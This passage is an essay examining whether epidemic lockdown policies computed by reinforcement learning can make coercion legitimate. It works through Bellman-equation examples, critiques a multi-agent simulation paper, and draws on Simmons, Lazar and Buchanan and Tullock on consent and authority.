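# Whether policies computed by reinforcement learning can legitimise coercion

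## What makes a policy optimal, and what makes coercion legitimate?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the situation faced next. A designer writes a formula for scoring results, and a program searches for the rule of action with the highest expected score over time. Controlling an epidemic is this kind of problem, and researchers have computed lockdown policies using several learning agents at once. Some go further and claim that such a policy, because it is the best one, justifies the lockdown to the people who must obey it. That claim belongs to political philosophy, because it is about when some people may force others to do things.

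As Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, economists use "policy" to mean a rule that a government sets, such as a tax schedule, while in reinforcement learning it means the decision rule of whoever or whatever is choosing. What a government imposes on travellers is therefore better called a measure or a restriction.

### A ministry's weekly choice

Suppose a health ministry decides every Monday whether to restrict travel for the coming week. In the language of the field the ministry is the agent, and the epidemic and the population are its environment. The state is the description of the situation on which the choice depends. A realistic one would include hospital beds, vaccination and much else, but two states are enough to show the method: infections are either low or high. The ministry has two actions, to leave travel open or to restrict it. (The state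 has to contain whatever helps to predict the following week. If people tire of restrictions, the number of weeks they have already endured belongs in it too.)

Each week brings a reward, which in this example is always zero or negative. Suppose a week of high infections subtracts 10 points and a week of restriction subtracts 4. These weights make one week of high infections as bad as two and a half weeks of restriction. Somebody has to choose that ratio, because no experiment can measure it.

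The ministry also needs a model, meaning the probability of each state next week given this week's state and action. It also needs a way to compare losses now with losses later, usually a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every week of delay. At γ = 0.9, a point lost next week counts as 0.9 of a point today, and a point lost ten weeks from now counts as about 0.35. At γ = 0, only the present week counts. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting keeps the total reward finite when the process has no end and favours reaching goals sooner.

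A policy fixes an action for every state, for example "restrict when infections are high, otherwise leave travel open". The ministry's objective is to find the policy that maximises the expected discounted reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where "expected" means averaged over everything that chance might bring, in proportion to its probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total from any starting state.

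With two states and two actions there are only four such policies, and one could work out the total for each. The number grows so fast with more states that this soon becomes hopeless. The way round it is the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

Here V\*(s) is the expected total from state s if the ministry acts optimally from then on, R(s,a) is this week's reward for action a, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The value of a state is this week's reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states, using the action that makes this sum largest. If the ministry knows the correct value of every state, it only has to look one week ahead to choose the best action. Murphy adds that only one set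 of values satisfies the equation, and that choosing the maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy.

The table below shows the ministry's problem with invented probabilities and γ = 0.9. The last column is the expected total if the ministry takes the action now and behaves optimally afterwards.

| Infections now | Action | Reward this week | Chance of low infections next week | Expected total |
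|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Leave open | 0 | 70% | −37.8 |
| Low | Restrict | −4 | 90% | −39.3 |
| High | Leave open | −10 | 20% | −54.1 |
| High | Restrict | −14 | 70% | −51.8 |

The optimal policy is to restrict travel in high weeks and leave it open in low ones. The calculation for the bottom row is −14 + 0.9 × (0.7 × −37.8 + 0.3 × −51.8) = −51.8.

A computer finds these values by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This procedure requires the probabilities to be written out in full. Reinforcement learning proper instead uses samples, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The samples nearly always come from a simulator, and Rawat remarks that in many applications the "learning" is a numerical method for solving the Bellman equation. On large problems the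 method is also approximate, with no general guarantee of reaching the optimum.

The optimal policy becomes never to restrict if the penalty for a week of restriction rises from 4 points to 10, or if the penalty stays at 4 but the discount factor falls to 0.5. The same happens if the weights and discount factor keep their original values but people evade the rules, so that restricting in a high week brings a 40% chance of low infections instead of 70%. In the first two cases, the epidemic is the same and only the ministry's valuation has changed. "Optimal" therefore always means optimal for a given model and reward function. Researchers in the field do not dispute this. Murphy leaves the discount factor and reward function to the designer, and Rawat describes engineers as typically taking the objective and dynamics as given and asking how to compute the policy.

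### Benefit, permission, duty and belief

Suppose the ministry's model is accurate, everyone would accept the weights, and restricting travel in a high week really does have the best results. A resident whom the police turn back at the railway station can agree with all of this and still object, because whether the ministry may impose the measure is a separate question from whether the measure is beneficial. It is a further question whether she has a duty to obey or merely faces a fine, and what the public believes about any of this is separate again.

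*Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), by the political philosopher A. John Simmons, is the standard treatment of the difference between benefiting people and being permitted to coerce them. Simmons argues that to justify something is to answer the objections to it. On a moral theory that demands the best, this means showing that no alternative is better, which he calls an "optimality justification". A computed optimum is a natural candidate for such a justification. Legitimacy, in Simmons's sense, is a state's exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they do not. He holds that this right must come from the state's dealings with the person concerned, which for John Locke, whom he follows, means the person's consent. Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and useful to its customers, and it may be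 good that it exists, but this does not entitle it to bill someone who never became a customer.

Many philosophers think Simmons's distinction is too sharp. Immanuel Kant argued that nobody's rights are secure outside a state, so everyone is obliged to enter one and accept its laws. The argument for having states is then also the argument for their right to command. For John Rawls, power is legitimate when its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse. Simmons answers that what people would reasonably accept is different from what they have accepted. By his own account, no existing state meets his standard, which many will take as a reason to look for a weaker one. But even Rawls's weaker standard requires more than good results. The people subject to the power must be able to endorse its terms, and a high score on a reward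 function does not show that they could.

Simmons's "legitimacy" combines two ideas that are easier to discuss separately. The first is the moral permissibility of exercising power over people, which we can keep calling legitimacy. The second is authority, a right to rule that gives people a duty, or at least a reason, to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* entry gives an example of legitimacy without authority. An army that occupies a territory in a just war may be morally justified in coercing the inhabitants, even though they often have no duty to obey it and may be justified in trying to escape. Similarly, a ministry could be permitted to close the stations even if the people it keeps at home have no duty to obey it.

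Residents often have good reasons of their own to do what the ministry orders. Someone with a fever ought to stay off the train whether or not there is a rule. If the ministry has authority, the order itself gives residents a duty to obey, even if they doubt its merits. Philosophers call such a duty content-independent. The encyclopedia contrasts this kind of authority with that of an expert, whose judgement gives people a reason to believe something but whose advice they may ignore. A computed policy by itself looks much more like expert advice.

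The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people living under it have a certain faith in it, and most social scientists have followed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) entry calls this the descriptive concept of legitimacy, as opposed to the normative one. A plainer name is perceived legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy matters a great deal in practice, since a travel restriction that nobody thinks rightful will need a lot of police. But it is poor evidence that the restriction is rightful. Simmons points out that if belief were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) also warns that automated decision systems carry an illusion of objectivity, which can make the power behind them look permissible when it is not.

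Epidemics complicate this picture because they are emergencies. Simmons allows that a particular act can be justified regardless of who performs it. Anyone may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp an overloaded lifeboat, and even the government of the Third Reich was justified in punishing rapists. Turning a visibly infected passenger away from a crowded train may be an act of this kind. A policy is harder to justify this way. It covers every future week and applies to the healthy as well as the sick, so a ministry that enforces it claims a standing power to direct people's movements, and it is hard to see how just anyone could have that power.

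### What, how and who

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the power that computational systems give to those who run them, sorts these issues into three questions. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Of any such power one can ask what its holders use it for, how they use it, and who they are to be using it. (His larger aim is to show that the powerful owe the public explanations.)

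An optimal policy is most directly relevant to the "what" question, which concerns ends. If the model and the weights are sound, restricting travel in high weeks serves a good end better than the alternatives in the model do.

"How" concerns the limits on power. Lazar wants those who hold power to have no more than their purpose requires and to follow clear rules that the public knows in advance. People who face an adverse decision must be able to see the reasons and contest them, and the public must be able to replace officials who break the rules. A policy with one fixed action per state is consistent in a certain way, but it provides no hearing at which a resident could dispute her fine.

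The "who" question concerns where the right to exercise power comes from. Lazar holds that the power to govern requires authorisation, which is a grant of power from those governed, through democratic processes. Some theorists think instead that using power wisely is enough. Stone and Mittelstadt, who adopt Lazar's three questions, illustrate why competence is not enough with the example of a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly. Even if you could manage her money far better than she does, you would have no right to take it over.

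Lazar concedes that a good enough end could make even authoritarian means permissible all things considered. But he adds that the objections would still leave a moral residue, and that the end excuses such means only when no less objectionable ones would achieve something comparably valuable. Optimisation cannot establish this last condition by itself, because it compares only the actions that someone put into the model. The ministry in the example included only open travel and restricted travel, so the computation does not show whether paid sick leave would have done as well.

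The question is whether a policy's optimality for some model and reward function can, alone or combined with something else, make it permissible for a government to enforce the policy on people who object. A further question is whether it can give those people a duty to comply.

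## How does the argument from optimality to legitimacy run?

Few researchers have spelled out how a computed optimum could make coercion legitimate. The fullest attempt is *Calculus of Consent via MARL* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), presented at a workshop on the political economy of reinforcement learning at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn at once in the same environment. The phrase "calculus of consent" comes from a book by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock on why people might agree to bind themselves to collective decisions.

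Hu and colleagues begin with a central government that wants its provinces to lock down, or an international association that wants the same of its members. Either body must explain why a region should accept a measure that damages its own economy, largely for the benefit of others. Hu and colleagues think governments explain this badly because the balance of costs and benefits is too complex for "human instincts", and that a government which cannot explain why a restriction is necessary loses legitimacy. They argue that computation can find the best solution and so provide the missing explanation. They conclude that the legitimacy of measures restricting individual liberty "can be justified by the optimality guarantee of the computational methods".

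The paper never defines legitimacy and uses the word in different senses. Early on, it remarks that a measure legitimate in one political system may not be so in another, because unitary states can enforce lockdowns more easily than federations. That point concerns compliance, or at most perceived legitimacy. The conclusion makes a much stronger claim about what can be justified.

### Five regions and one outbreak

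The simulation has five regions of ten million people each, with 5,000 travellers a day on every route between them. One, the source region, starts with 2,000 infections, and nothing in the model can contain its epidemic. Everyone is susceptible, infected, in hospital or recovered. Regional governments can count hospital patients but cannot tell healthy people from infected people without symptoms. At each time step, people travel and then the disease spreads within each region.

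Each region is a learning agent with one kind of decision to make: what fraction of the travellers from each other region to admit. It controls arrivals only, and it decides for four time steps at once. Its reward at each step is minus the sum of two costs, one for illness and one for the travel it blocks:

$$C_{\text{illness}} = k\,e^{H/H_0} \qquad\qquad C_{\text{travel}} = e^{L/L_0} \times b$$

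In the illness cost, H measures the region's hospital patients, k sets the cost at the start of an outbreak, and H₀ is the region's "pandemic-tolerance level", representing its medical resources. In the travel cost, b is the fraction of incoming travel the region currently blocks. L is a running total of past blocking, with older blocking counting for less, and L₀ is the "lockdown-tolerance level", representing how well the region's economy copes with closure.

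Both formulas come from *Reinforced Epidemic Control* (Song, Zong and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study with three of the same authors, in which a single program controlled a whole city. The study uses exponentials for two reasons. A city can treat a few patients cheaply, but the cost rises steeply once hospitals are full. People also tolerate a short restriction much better than a long one, so each further day of closure should carry a larger penalty than the last.

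The four regions other than the source cover the four combinations of high and low tolerance. The high values are three times the low ones. Because illness cost grows exponentially with the number of patients, the same number of patients that raises a high-tolerance region's cost 2.7-fold raises a low-tolerance region's 20-fold.

Hu and colleagues then make each region care about the others to an adjustable degree. Region i does not maximise its own reward Rᵢ but a mixed reward:

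$$\tilde{R}_i = R_i + \alpha \sum_{j} R_j$$

The sum, which they call the global reward or the common interest of all regions, runs over all five regions. The number α is the "collaboration level". At α = 0.01, a region's own reward counts 101 times as much as any other region's. At α = 0.40 it counts 3.5 times as much, and at α = 10 it counts 1.1 times as much, which is close to impartial.

Neural networks do the learning. Each region has one network that chooses how much travel to admit and another that estimates the region's own long-run reward from that choice. All regions share a further network that estimates the long-run global reward. The first network gradually adjusts its choices to raise the weighted sum of the two estimates. (Separating the estimates helps because every region's situation keeps shifting as its neighbours learn.)

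The reward in Hu and colleagues' model counts neither illness nor confinement as a loss to the source region's ten million residents, the people whom everyone else wants to keep out. This matters a good deal for a claim about legitimacy. Because the outbreak in the source region is uncontainable by design, the model leaves illness there out of that region's reward, and therefore out of the global reward. That is a sensible simplification for studying how the other four regions cooperate. But the travel cost also counts only arrivals, so when other regions turn away travellers from the source, the loss is counted against the regions that refused them. As a result, nothing the other regions do can change the source region's reward.

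### What the computation found

Hu and colleagues trained the agents ten times at each of the three values of α, from different random starting points, and kept the run with the highest reward. They compared the results with two simple rules. Under the fixed rule, every region always admits half of all travellers. Under the threshold rule, a region closes completely when it has more than a set number of hospital patients, unless it has already blocked so much travel that further closure would hurt its economy too badly. In all other cases, it opens completely.

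| Policy | Global reward | Mean hospital patients | Peak hospital patients | Share of travel admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 64.16 | 88.29 | 276.68 | 0.5000 |
| Threshold rule | 88.82 | 92.65 | 202.17 | 0.8198 |
| Learned, α = 0.01 | 103.89 | 59.46 | 373.25 | 0.7753 |
| Learned, α = 0.40 | 106.97 | 31.29 | 327.90 | 0.7090 |
| Learned, α = 10 | 108.13 | 27.21 | 232.73 | 0.6909 |

All three learned policies beat both rules on global reward and on the average number of patients. Hu and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that the learned policies allow more travel than both rules. The threshold rule allows more travel than any of the learned policies and has the lowest peak number of hospital patients. A health minister concerned mainly with peak hospital numbers and travel could reasonably prefer the threshold rule, although it leaves more than three times as many people in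 hospital on average as the policy learned at α = 10.

The formulas imply that all the rewards should be negative, but the published figures are positive, and the paper does not explain why. If the figures have been shifted or rescaled, differences between rows are still meaningful but percentages are not. The lead over the threshold rule is 15.07 points at α = 0.01, when the regions are almost entirely selfish, and 19.31 points at α = 10. Collaboration, which the paper aims to legitimate, therefore adds 4.24 points. The paper reports only the best of ten runs and does not indicate how much the runs varied, so it is hard to know how much of that gain is luck.

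The rise in the total is also not very surprising, since the agents have more incentive to raise it. The experiment confirms that the training works and that the regions can find ways to help one another, but it does not answer the original question of why a region with a low α should adopt a high one.

The results for each type of region are more revealing. The table shows the share of travel admitted, then the mean number of hospital patients.

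| Medical resources | Tolerance of lockdown | α = 0.01 | α = 0.40 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1.000; 102.76 | 0.800; 89.00 | 0.720; 60.80 |
| High | Low | 1.000; 103.84 | 1.000; 20.35 | 0.737; 8.54 |
| Low | High | 0.200; 0.00 | 0.261; 7.89 | 0.307; 31.22 |
| Low | Low | 0.801; 32.25 | 0.852; 7.93 | 0.850; 8.26 |

When the regions are selfish, those with good hospitals leave their borders open and accept the infections. The region with weak hospitals and a strong economy closes almost completely and has no patients. The region with weak hospitals and a weak economy blocks all travel at first, but the rising cost of closure then forces it to open.

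As α rises, the regions with good hospitals begin to turn travellers away, which keeps infections from passing through them to everyone else. The region that is weak in both respects now admits slightly more travel and has about a quarter as many patients. This is the paper's best evidence, because the neighbours' restraint protects a region that could not protect itself, and it would be hard to predict how much restraint was needed.

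Hu and colleagues describe the overall pattern as the strong protecting the weak, but this does not fit the region with weak hospitals and a robust economy, where the average number of patients rises from zero to 31. That region also admits more travel than before, so it loses less from closure. Because they do not report rewards by region type, we cannot tell whether it is worse off overall. But a resident who falls ill there could fairly ask why her region, with few hospital beds, should have opened its borders further to raise the total reward.

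### The argument in five premises

Hu and colleagues do not set their reasoning out formally. To get from the computation to their conclusion, they need something like this:

1. The right goal for the regions together is the highest possible sum of their rewards.
2. The model correctly predicts what restrictions do to illness and travel.
3. The computed policy is optimal for that goal and that model.
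4. If a policy achieves the highest sum, the people it restricts have a reason to accept it.
5. If people have such a reason to accept a restriction, a government may force them to comply.

It follows that a government may enforce the computed policy.

The experiment is directly relevant only to the claim that the policy is optimal, and it does not prove that claim. Deep neural networks do not guarantee an optimal policy, and the need to pick the best of ten runs suggests that training does not reliably find one. But the argument could work with a weaker claim. If the policy is clearly better than every alternative anyone has proposed, that might be reason enough to accept it, and governments hardly ever have stronger grounds for a policy. The comparison with the two simple rules provides a modest amount of evidence for this weaker claim.

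The goal and the model are assumptions. Calling the sum of rewards the common interest does not show that it is the right thing to maximise, and someone had to choose the tolerance levels and formulas behind it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge one serious limitation of the model, that regions can only block travel. A region cannot test people, pay them to stay at home or impose measures within its own borders. They note that a neighbour might be happy to admit more travellers if the source region controlled its epidemic better.

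The fourth premise can mean two things. It might mean that a person has a moral reason to accept a loss whenever others gain more than she loses. Utilitarians believe this, but many people do not, at least when the loss is large. Or it might mean that everyone has a selfish reason to accept the policy, because everyone comes out ahead. This would be far more persuasive to a reluctant region, and it is closer to Buchanan and Tullock's view that individuals agree because each expects to benefit. But the results don't show that everyone comes out ahead. Between α = 0.01 and α = 10, only the region that is weak in both respects gets more travel and fewer patients. The two with good hospitals get fewer patients but less travel, and the remaining one gets more travel but also more patients.

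The fifth premise moves from what people have good reason to do to what they may be forced to do. Most people have a good reason to give blood, but hardly anyone thinks the police may therefore take them to the clinic. Simmons would say that whether people may be forced is a separate question. The argument's defenders can reply that epidemics are different because a refusal endangers other people. They can also appeal to the theory of public goods, which are things like clean air that benefit everyone whether or not they have contributed. Epidemic control is a public good, so each region is tempted to leave the sacrifices to its neighbours. If every region does this, all of them may end up worse off, and a rule that binds everyone can prevent that outcome.

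That reply is strong. It makes coercion permissible in some, but not all, cases where people have a reason to accept a restriction. It also depends on who would gain and who would lose if everyone complied, which is difficult to work out without a calculation.

### What a calculation can show

People are bad at judging how fast epidemics grow. In March 2020, as US cases rose fast, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*). On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, because they assumed it was linear rather than exponential. In another experiment, participants learned that cases were doubling every three days and then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Those who had to work it out in three-day steps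 gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed at once, and they supported social distancing and lockdown more.

Knowing about the bias does not prevent it. In an experiment reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, large majorities expected other people to underestimate the growth in cases, then made the same kind of mistake themselves. They also badly underestimated the benefit of slowing an epidemic.

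So some opposition to a lockdown rests on a mistake about numbers that a calculation can correct. This supports the idea that showing people the sums can give them a reason they lacked. But anybody can do the sums that Lammers and colleagues used by hand. Their result supports explaining exponential growth to people, but falls far short of justifying trust in a neural network.

The better argument for heavy computation is that it can find ways to restrict people less. A government that can declare or lift a lockdown every Monday for two years (104 weeks) has about 2 × 10³¹ possible schedules. In *Disease control as an optimization problem*, Navascués, Budroni and Guryanova (2021) searched for the one with the fewest days of lockdown that kept critical care within capacity in a model of Covid-19. They used gradient descent, which improves a schedule in small steps, rather than reinforcement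 learning. The schedule they found had 27 separate lockdowns totalling 371 days. When they allowed lockdowns to start and end on any day, with at most nine of them, the total fell to 338 days. They stress that neither schedule is a proposal to a government and that the method may miss the true optimum. Still, a committee would probably not have come up with the first schedule, and 33 fewer days at home would matter to the people confined.

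Song and colleagues found a similar result in a simulated epidemic in Beijing. A flat rule that allowed 15% of travel between districts kept infections down to about 10 in an average district of 1,686 people. The learned policy allowed 76% of travel, with about 19 infections. A threshold rule much like the one in the 2021 paper allowed 57%, yet more than 1,000 people were infected in the average district. The learned policy did better because it restricted particular routes at particular times, while the human-designed rules closed whole districts or the whole city.

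Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, reviewed 13 such studies and found that learned policies generally did better in simulation than rules of thumb or the policies governments had used. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's ability to find strategies experts might overlook. They also warn that real populations may not behave like simulated ones.

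Together, these points make a serious case. If governments should restrict liberty no more than they need to, they have a duty to look for less restrictive measures, and a computer can search far more of them than an official can. If it finds a gentler policy that works as well, the harsher one is very hard to defend. A government also has better grounds for calling a sacrifice necessary when a wide search finds nothing gentler that works as well, at least among the options and under the assumptions of the model. Leaders could then see how their regions benefit from one another's restraint.

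However, it is easier to use a calculation to rule out a coercive measure than to justify one. A harsh lockdown is unjustified if a milder measure would achieve the same result and people could actually follow it. Showing that no such measure exists is not enough to justify the lockdown, because its purpose must also be worth the sacrifice and the government must have the right to demand that sacrifice.

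### The more modest alternative

Most researchers who apply reinforcement learning to epidemics claim much less. *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning* (Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam, 2020), written in the first months of the pandemic, studies lockdowns in India with a model of 640 districts. At the start of each week, a neural network takes eight facts about a district as input, such as the share of people with symptoms there and in the country as a whole, and either leaves the district open or locks it down for seven days.

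The reward for a simulated year falls with each death, each infection and each day of lockdown. With the paper's weights, a week of lockdown in an average district of two million people lowers the reward as much as 0.4 infections or 0.15 deaths, so one death counts as much as about six and a half weeks of lockdown there.

Over the year, the learned policy imposed fewer lockdowns than threshold rules and led to fewer infections and deaths. When each district locked down above four symptomatic people per million and reopened below that level, between 180 and 315 districts were closed at any time throughout the year, and the number of infected people stayed at around 9,000. The learned policy closed many more districts at the outset and reopened them slowly.

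This result looks stronger than the one in the 2021 paper because the learned policy did better on both health and liberty. Yet Khadilkar and colleagues offer only a decision support tool and draw no conclusion about legitimacy. They write that none of them is an expert on communicable diseases and that nobody should use the results "without context for designing public policy". They leave the weights to "the user's preferences" and point out that different weights would produce a different policy.

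Khadilkar and colleagues need fewer premises than an official who uses their tool. They claim only that, given their weights and model, their policy scores better than the obvious alternatives. The official also has to defend the claims that the goal is right, that people have a reason to accept the outcome, and that the government may enforce it.

Researchers still usually take the modest approach of presenting their systems as decision support. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025) do so in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*. They tested two controllers on data from England and found that both would have put far less strain on intensive care over 300 days than the government's actual measures did. Bolshov and Chumachenko recommend that learning agents across the field serve as "transparent decision-support tools rather than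 autonomous enforcers". Liu, Liu and Liu (2026) report in *Empowering Epidemic Response* that work on coordination between regions, the subject of the 2021 paper, remains scarce.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2022), three of whom also wrote the 2021 paper, take a different position in *Pandemic policy assessment by artificial intelligence*. They think it more useful to show governments how several measures compare under different conditions than to give them a single optimal policy, and they accept that public decisions require more than the results of reinforcement learning. They still maintain that analysing the costs, benefits and risks of the alternatives "not only supports but also legitimates governmental decisions". An open comparison is easier to defend than a single optimum, because officials and the public can see what they would be giving up under each option. But it still compares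 only the merits of the measures, so it does no more than a single optimum to establish a right to enforce one of them.

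## Have the people who are restricted consented?

Hu and colleagues present their simulation as computational support for Buchanan and Tullock's theory. They read *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) as showing that people should waive some of their liberty when a calculation of interests favours it. In the book, however, each person does the calculation for herself and can refuse. Buchanan and Tullock look for rules that a self-interested person would accept when everybody else has to accept them too, and say they need not ask whether a rule serves "social welfare".

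### What it costs to decide together

In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock consider two costs that a person faces when a group makes decisions. External costs are the losses she expects from other people's actions, including decisions the group makes against her wishes. Decision-making costs are the time and effort she spends reaching agreement. Both depend on how many members have to agree.

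External costs fall as that number rises, because fewer decisions that she dislikes go through. They reach zero only at unanimity, when she can block anything that would leave her worse off. Under any weaker rule she may be in the minority, which must accept the decision and cannot claim damages. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, Buchanan and Tullock point out that this fits the economist's definition of an externality, like smoke from a neighbour's factory. They were surprised that economists had written so much about externalities like smoke but almost nothing about those caused by voting.

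Reaching a decision takes more time and effort as the number of people who must agree rises, and the increase is very steep near unanimity. If any three of five members are enough, the others can replace a member who asks for too much. If all five must agree, no one can be replaced, so each can hold out for the whole gain.

Buchanan and Tullock draw these costs as two curves and add them together. The table adds the same two costs, using invented numbers for one region in a group of five. The group might use its power to buy vaccines jointly or to close borders.

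| Regions that must agree | External costs, vaccines | External costs, borders | Decision-making costs | Total, vaccines | Total, borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 13 | 55 | 1 | 14 | 56 |
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 3 | 11 | 51 |
| 4 | 4 | 35 | 6 | 10 | 41 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

For vaccines, the cheapest rule is that four regions must agree. If the others face similar costs, all five can accept this rule in advance, knowing that some decisions will go against them. This is how unanimous consent can produce a rule that is weaker than unanimity. (A simple majority has no special standing here. Buchanan and Tullock think 51% is not much better than 49%.)

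The border column follows what they say about decisions that restrict established rights. Because such decisions can do a person great damage, external costs stay high until nearly everyone has to agree. They give the example of zoning in some American towns, where the owners of a fifth of the nearby property can block a change in how a plot may be used. If a region cannot get that kind of protection, its residents may prefer to have no collective power and put up with what their neighbours do. Lockdowns are therefore among the decisions that, under the theory, require the most agreement.

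### Paying for agreement

A measure can win unanimous consent without benefiting everyone directly, because those who gain can pay those who lose. Suppose closing a border leaves a hardy region worse off by 2 and a vulnerable region better off by 5. A program that maximises the sum will close the border, because the total rises by 3. The hardy region will refuse unless its neighbour pays it more than 2, and the neighbour comes out ahead only if it pays less than 5.

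Buchanan and Tullock hold that the test of unanimity and the test of compensation are the same, since the right compensation is whatever secures agreement. If a factory's smoke costs the residents more than it saves the owners, a tax on the residents that pays for cleaner equipment could win everybody's vote. They conclude that if no payment could win everybody's vote, even with costless bargaining, the supposed harm was "only apparent and not real".

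Someone must actually pay the losers. The political scientist Douglas Rae notes in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that some economists ask only whether the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. He says this brings "efficiency" almost all the way back to Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. A rise in the global reward shows at most that the winners could compensate the losers, and only if a point of reward is worth the same amount of money in every region.

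The regions in Hu and colleagues' model cannot compensate one another. The paper doesn't report each region's reward, so readers cannot work out which regions would have needed compensation or how much. Its conclusion does say that regions more resilient to lockdown tend to sacrifice "a mild portion" of their own utility. Without compensation, a self-interested region would vote against this sacrifice. Hu and colleagues call this restraint voluntary, but the regions show it because the designers raised α, the weight each region gives to everyone's reward.

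The region that most needs its neighbours to close their borders has a weak economy, so it may be unable to pay even the minimum compensation of 2. A utilitarian could fairly count this against the compensation test, which makes protection depend on payment.

The parties to any such sale would also be governments. Viktor Vanberg, an economist in Buchanan's tradition, collects Buchanan's statements on legitimacy in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose* (2026). Buchanan held that legitimacy comes, at one level or another, only from the voluntary consent of individuals. In the simulation, five agents act for fifty million people. A regional government might accept a payment of 3 and count itself better off while a hotel owner near the border loses her business and receives nothing. She could not have consented in any sense unless she had at least authorised her government to make such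 bargains.

### Agreement as a test

Buchanan and Tullock give experts a useful but modest role. An economist may propose a change as "presumed Pareto-optimal", meaning she expects it to make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Her proposal is a hypothesis about what people want. Unanimous agreement supports it, and anything less tends to refute it. A computed lockdown policy would be the same kind of hypothesis, and a rather good one if the search behind it was thorough. Somebody would have to test it by offering it to real regions, along with a schedule of payments.

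A region may refuse a deal that would benefit it in the hope of a better one, so a refusal does not prove that the deal wouldn't benefit it. In their next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that rational bargainers will eventually find a deal that leaves no further mutual gains, but that the haggling may take more time and effort than the deal is worth. Computing what everyone would have agreed to might save that time and effort.

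Buchanan later argued that such a computation is impossible. *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), a short note about markets, disputes the common claim that an all-knowing planner could reproduce the results of free exchange. Economists who make this claim assume that people already have complete preferences, so a planner who knew these and the available resources could calculate the outcome. Buchanan replies that people form their preferences as they choose. An economist can describe them afterwards as if they had been maximising some function, but the function did not exist beforehand. Since people do not know what they will choose until they are choosing, he thinks it logically impossible for a designer to know.

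On this view, the simulated regions lack the one ability that matters, which is to discover what they want. Their designers fixed the reward function before training began, so the agents can learn only how to maximise it. A real government might find out only during negotiations that it would close its border in exchange for hospital beds, or that its voters would not accept a closure whatever they were offered in return.

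Buchanan surely overstates the case. Most people's wish to stay out of hospital is stable and easy to predict, and nobody could make a sensible offer without some idea of what the other side will accept. His argument also assumes that a choice somebody could predict with certainty would not be free, which many philosophers deny. But his conclusion about consent does not need this assumption. Even if an estate agent could predict perfectly that a woman would sell her house at a certain price, she would still own it until she sold it.

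### What a veto protects

If closing a border during an epidemic requires unanimity, one region can veto the closure, and people in a vulnerable region will catch a disease they never agreed to be exposed to. Rae argues that nobody can escape this kind of vulnerability in politics, because a government that does nothing has also chosen a policy, and private individuals go on harming one another in the meantime. A strict unanimity rule, he adds, would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while somebody else's sick child went hungry. He concludes that a right of consent for everyone is logically unattainable.

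A contributor to Liberty Fund's online discussion *Liberty Matters* (2013) defends Buchanan against the charge of favouring existing arrangements, arguing that the status quo is only the starting point for his analysis and has no moral weight. The starting point still determines who pays, though. If borders begin open, the vulnerable region has to pay at least 2 to get its neighbour's border closed. If they begin closed, the hardy region would have to pay at least 5, its neighbour's loss, to open its own. It would gain only 2, so the border stays closed and nobody pays. If payments are impossible, as in Hu and colleagues' model, each region vetoes the change it dislikes, and whichever rule was already in force remains.

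If Rae is right, legitimate restrictions cannot all require the consent of everyone affected, and a lockdown is not illegitimate merely because some people object. But this does not help an argument that relies on consent. If somebody has to give way without agreeing, a defender of the computed policy needs a reason other than consent why it should be the people the computation selects.

### Agreeing to the computer in advance

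The best reply on behalf of Hu and colleagues is that people could consent to the procedure before anyone knows what it will order. Delay is harmful in an epidemic. If cases double every three days, they multiply 128-fold during three weeks of negotiation. Suppose this raises the decision-making cost of unanimity in the table from 20 to 50. The rule with the lowest cost for closing borders is then agreement by four of the five regions. To save still more time, all five regions might decide before any outbreak to let a computer set the restrictions, and each would then have consented to the restrictions that followed.

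Buchanan and Tullock's theory leaves some room for this. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they observe that dictatorship would be the most efficient arrangement if only decision-making costs mattered. They also grant that giving all power to one decision-maker might look rational if the common good were easy to identify and everyone sincerely pursued it. But they object that people's interests differ, and that nobody who fears harm from a dictator's decisions would rationally agree to have one.

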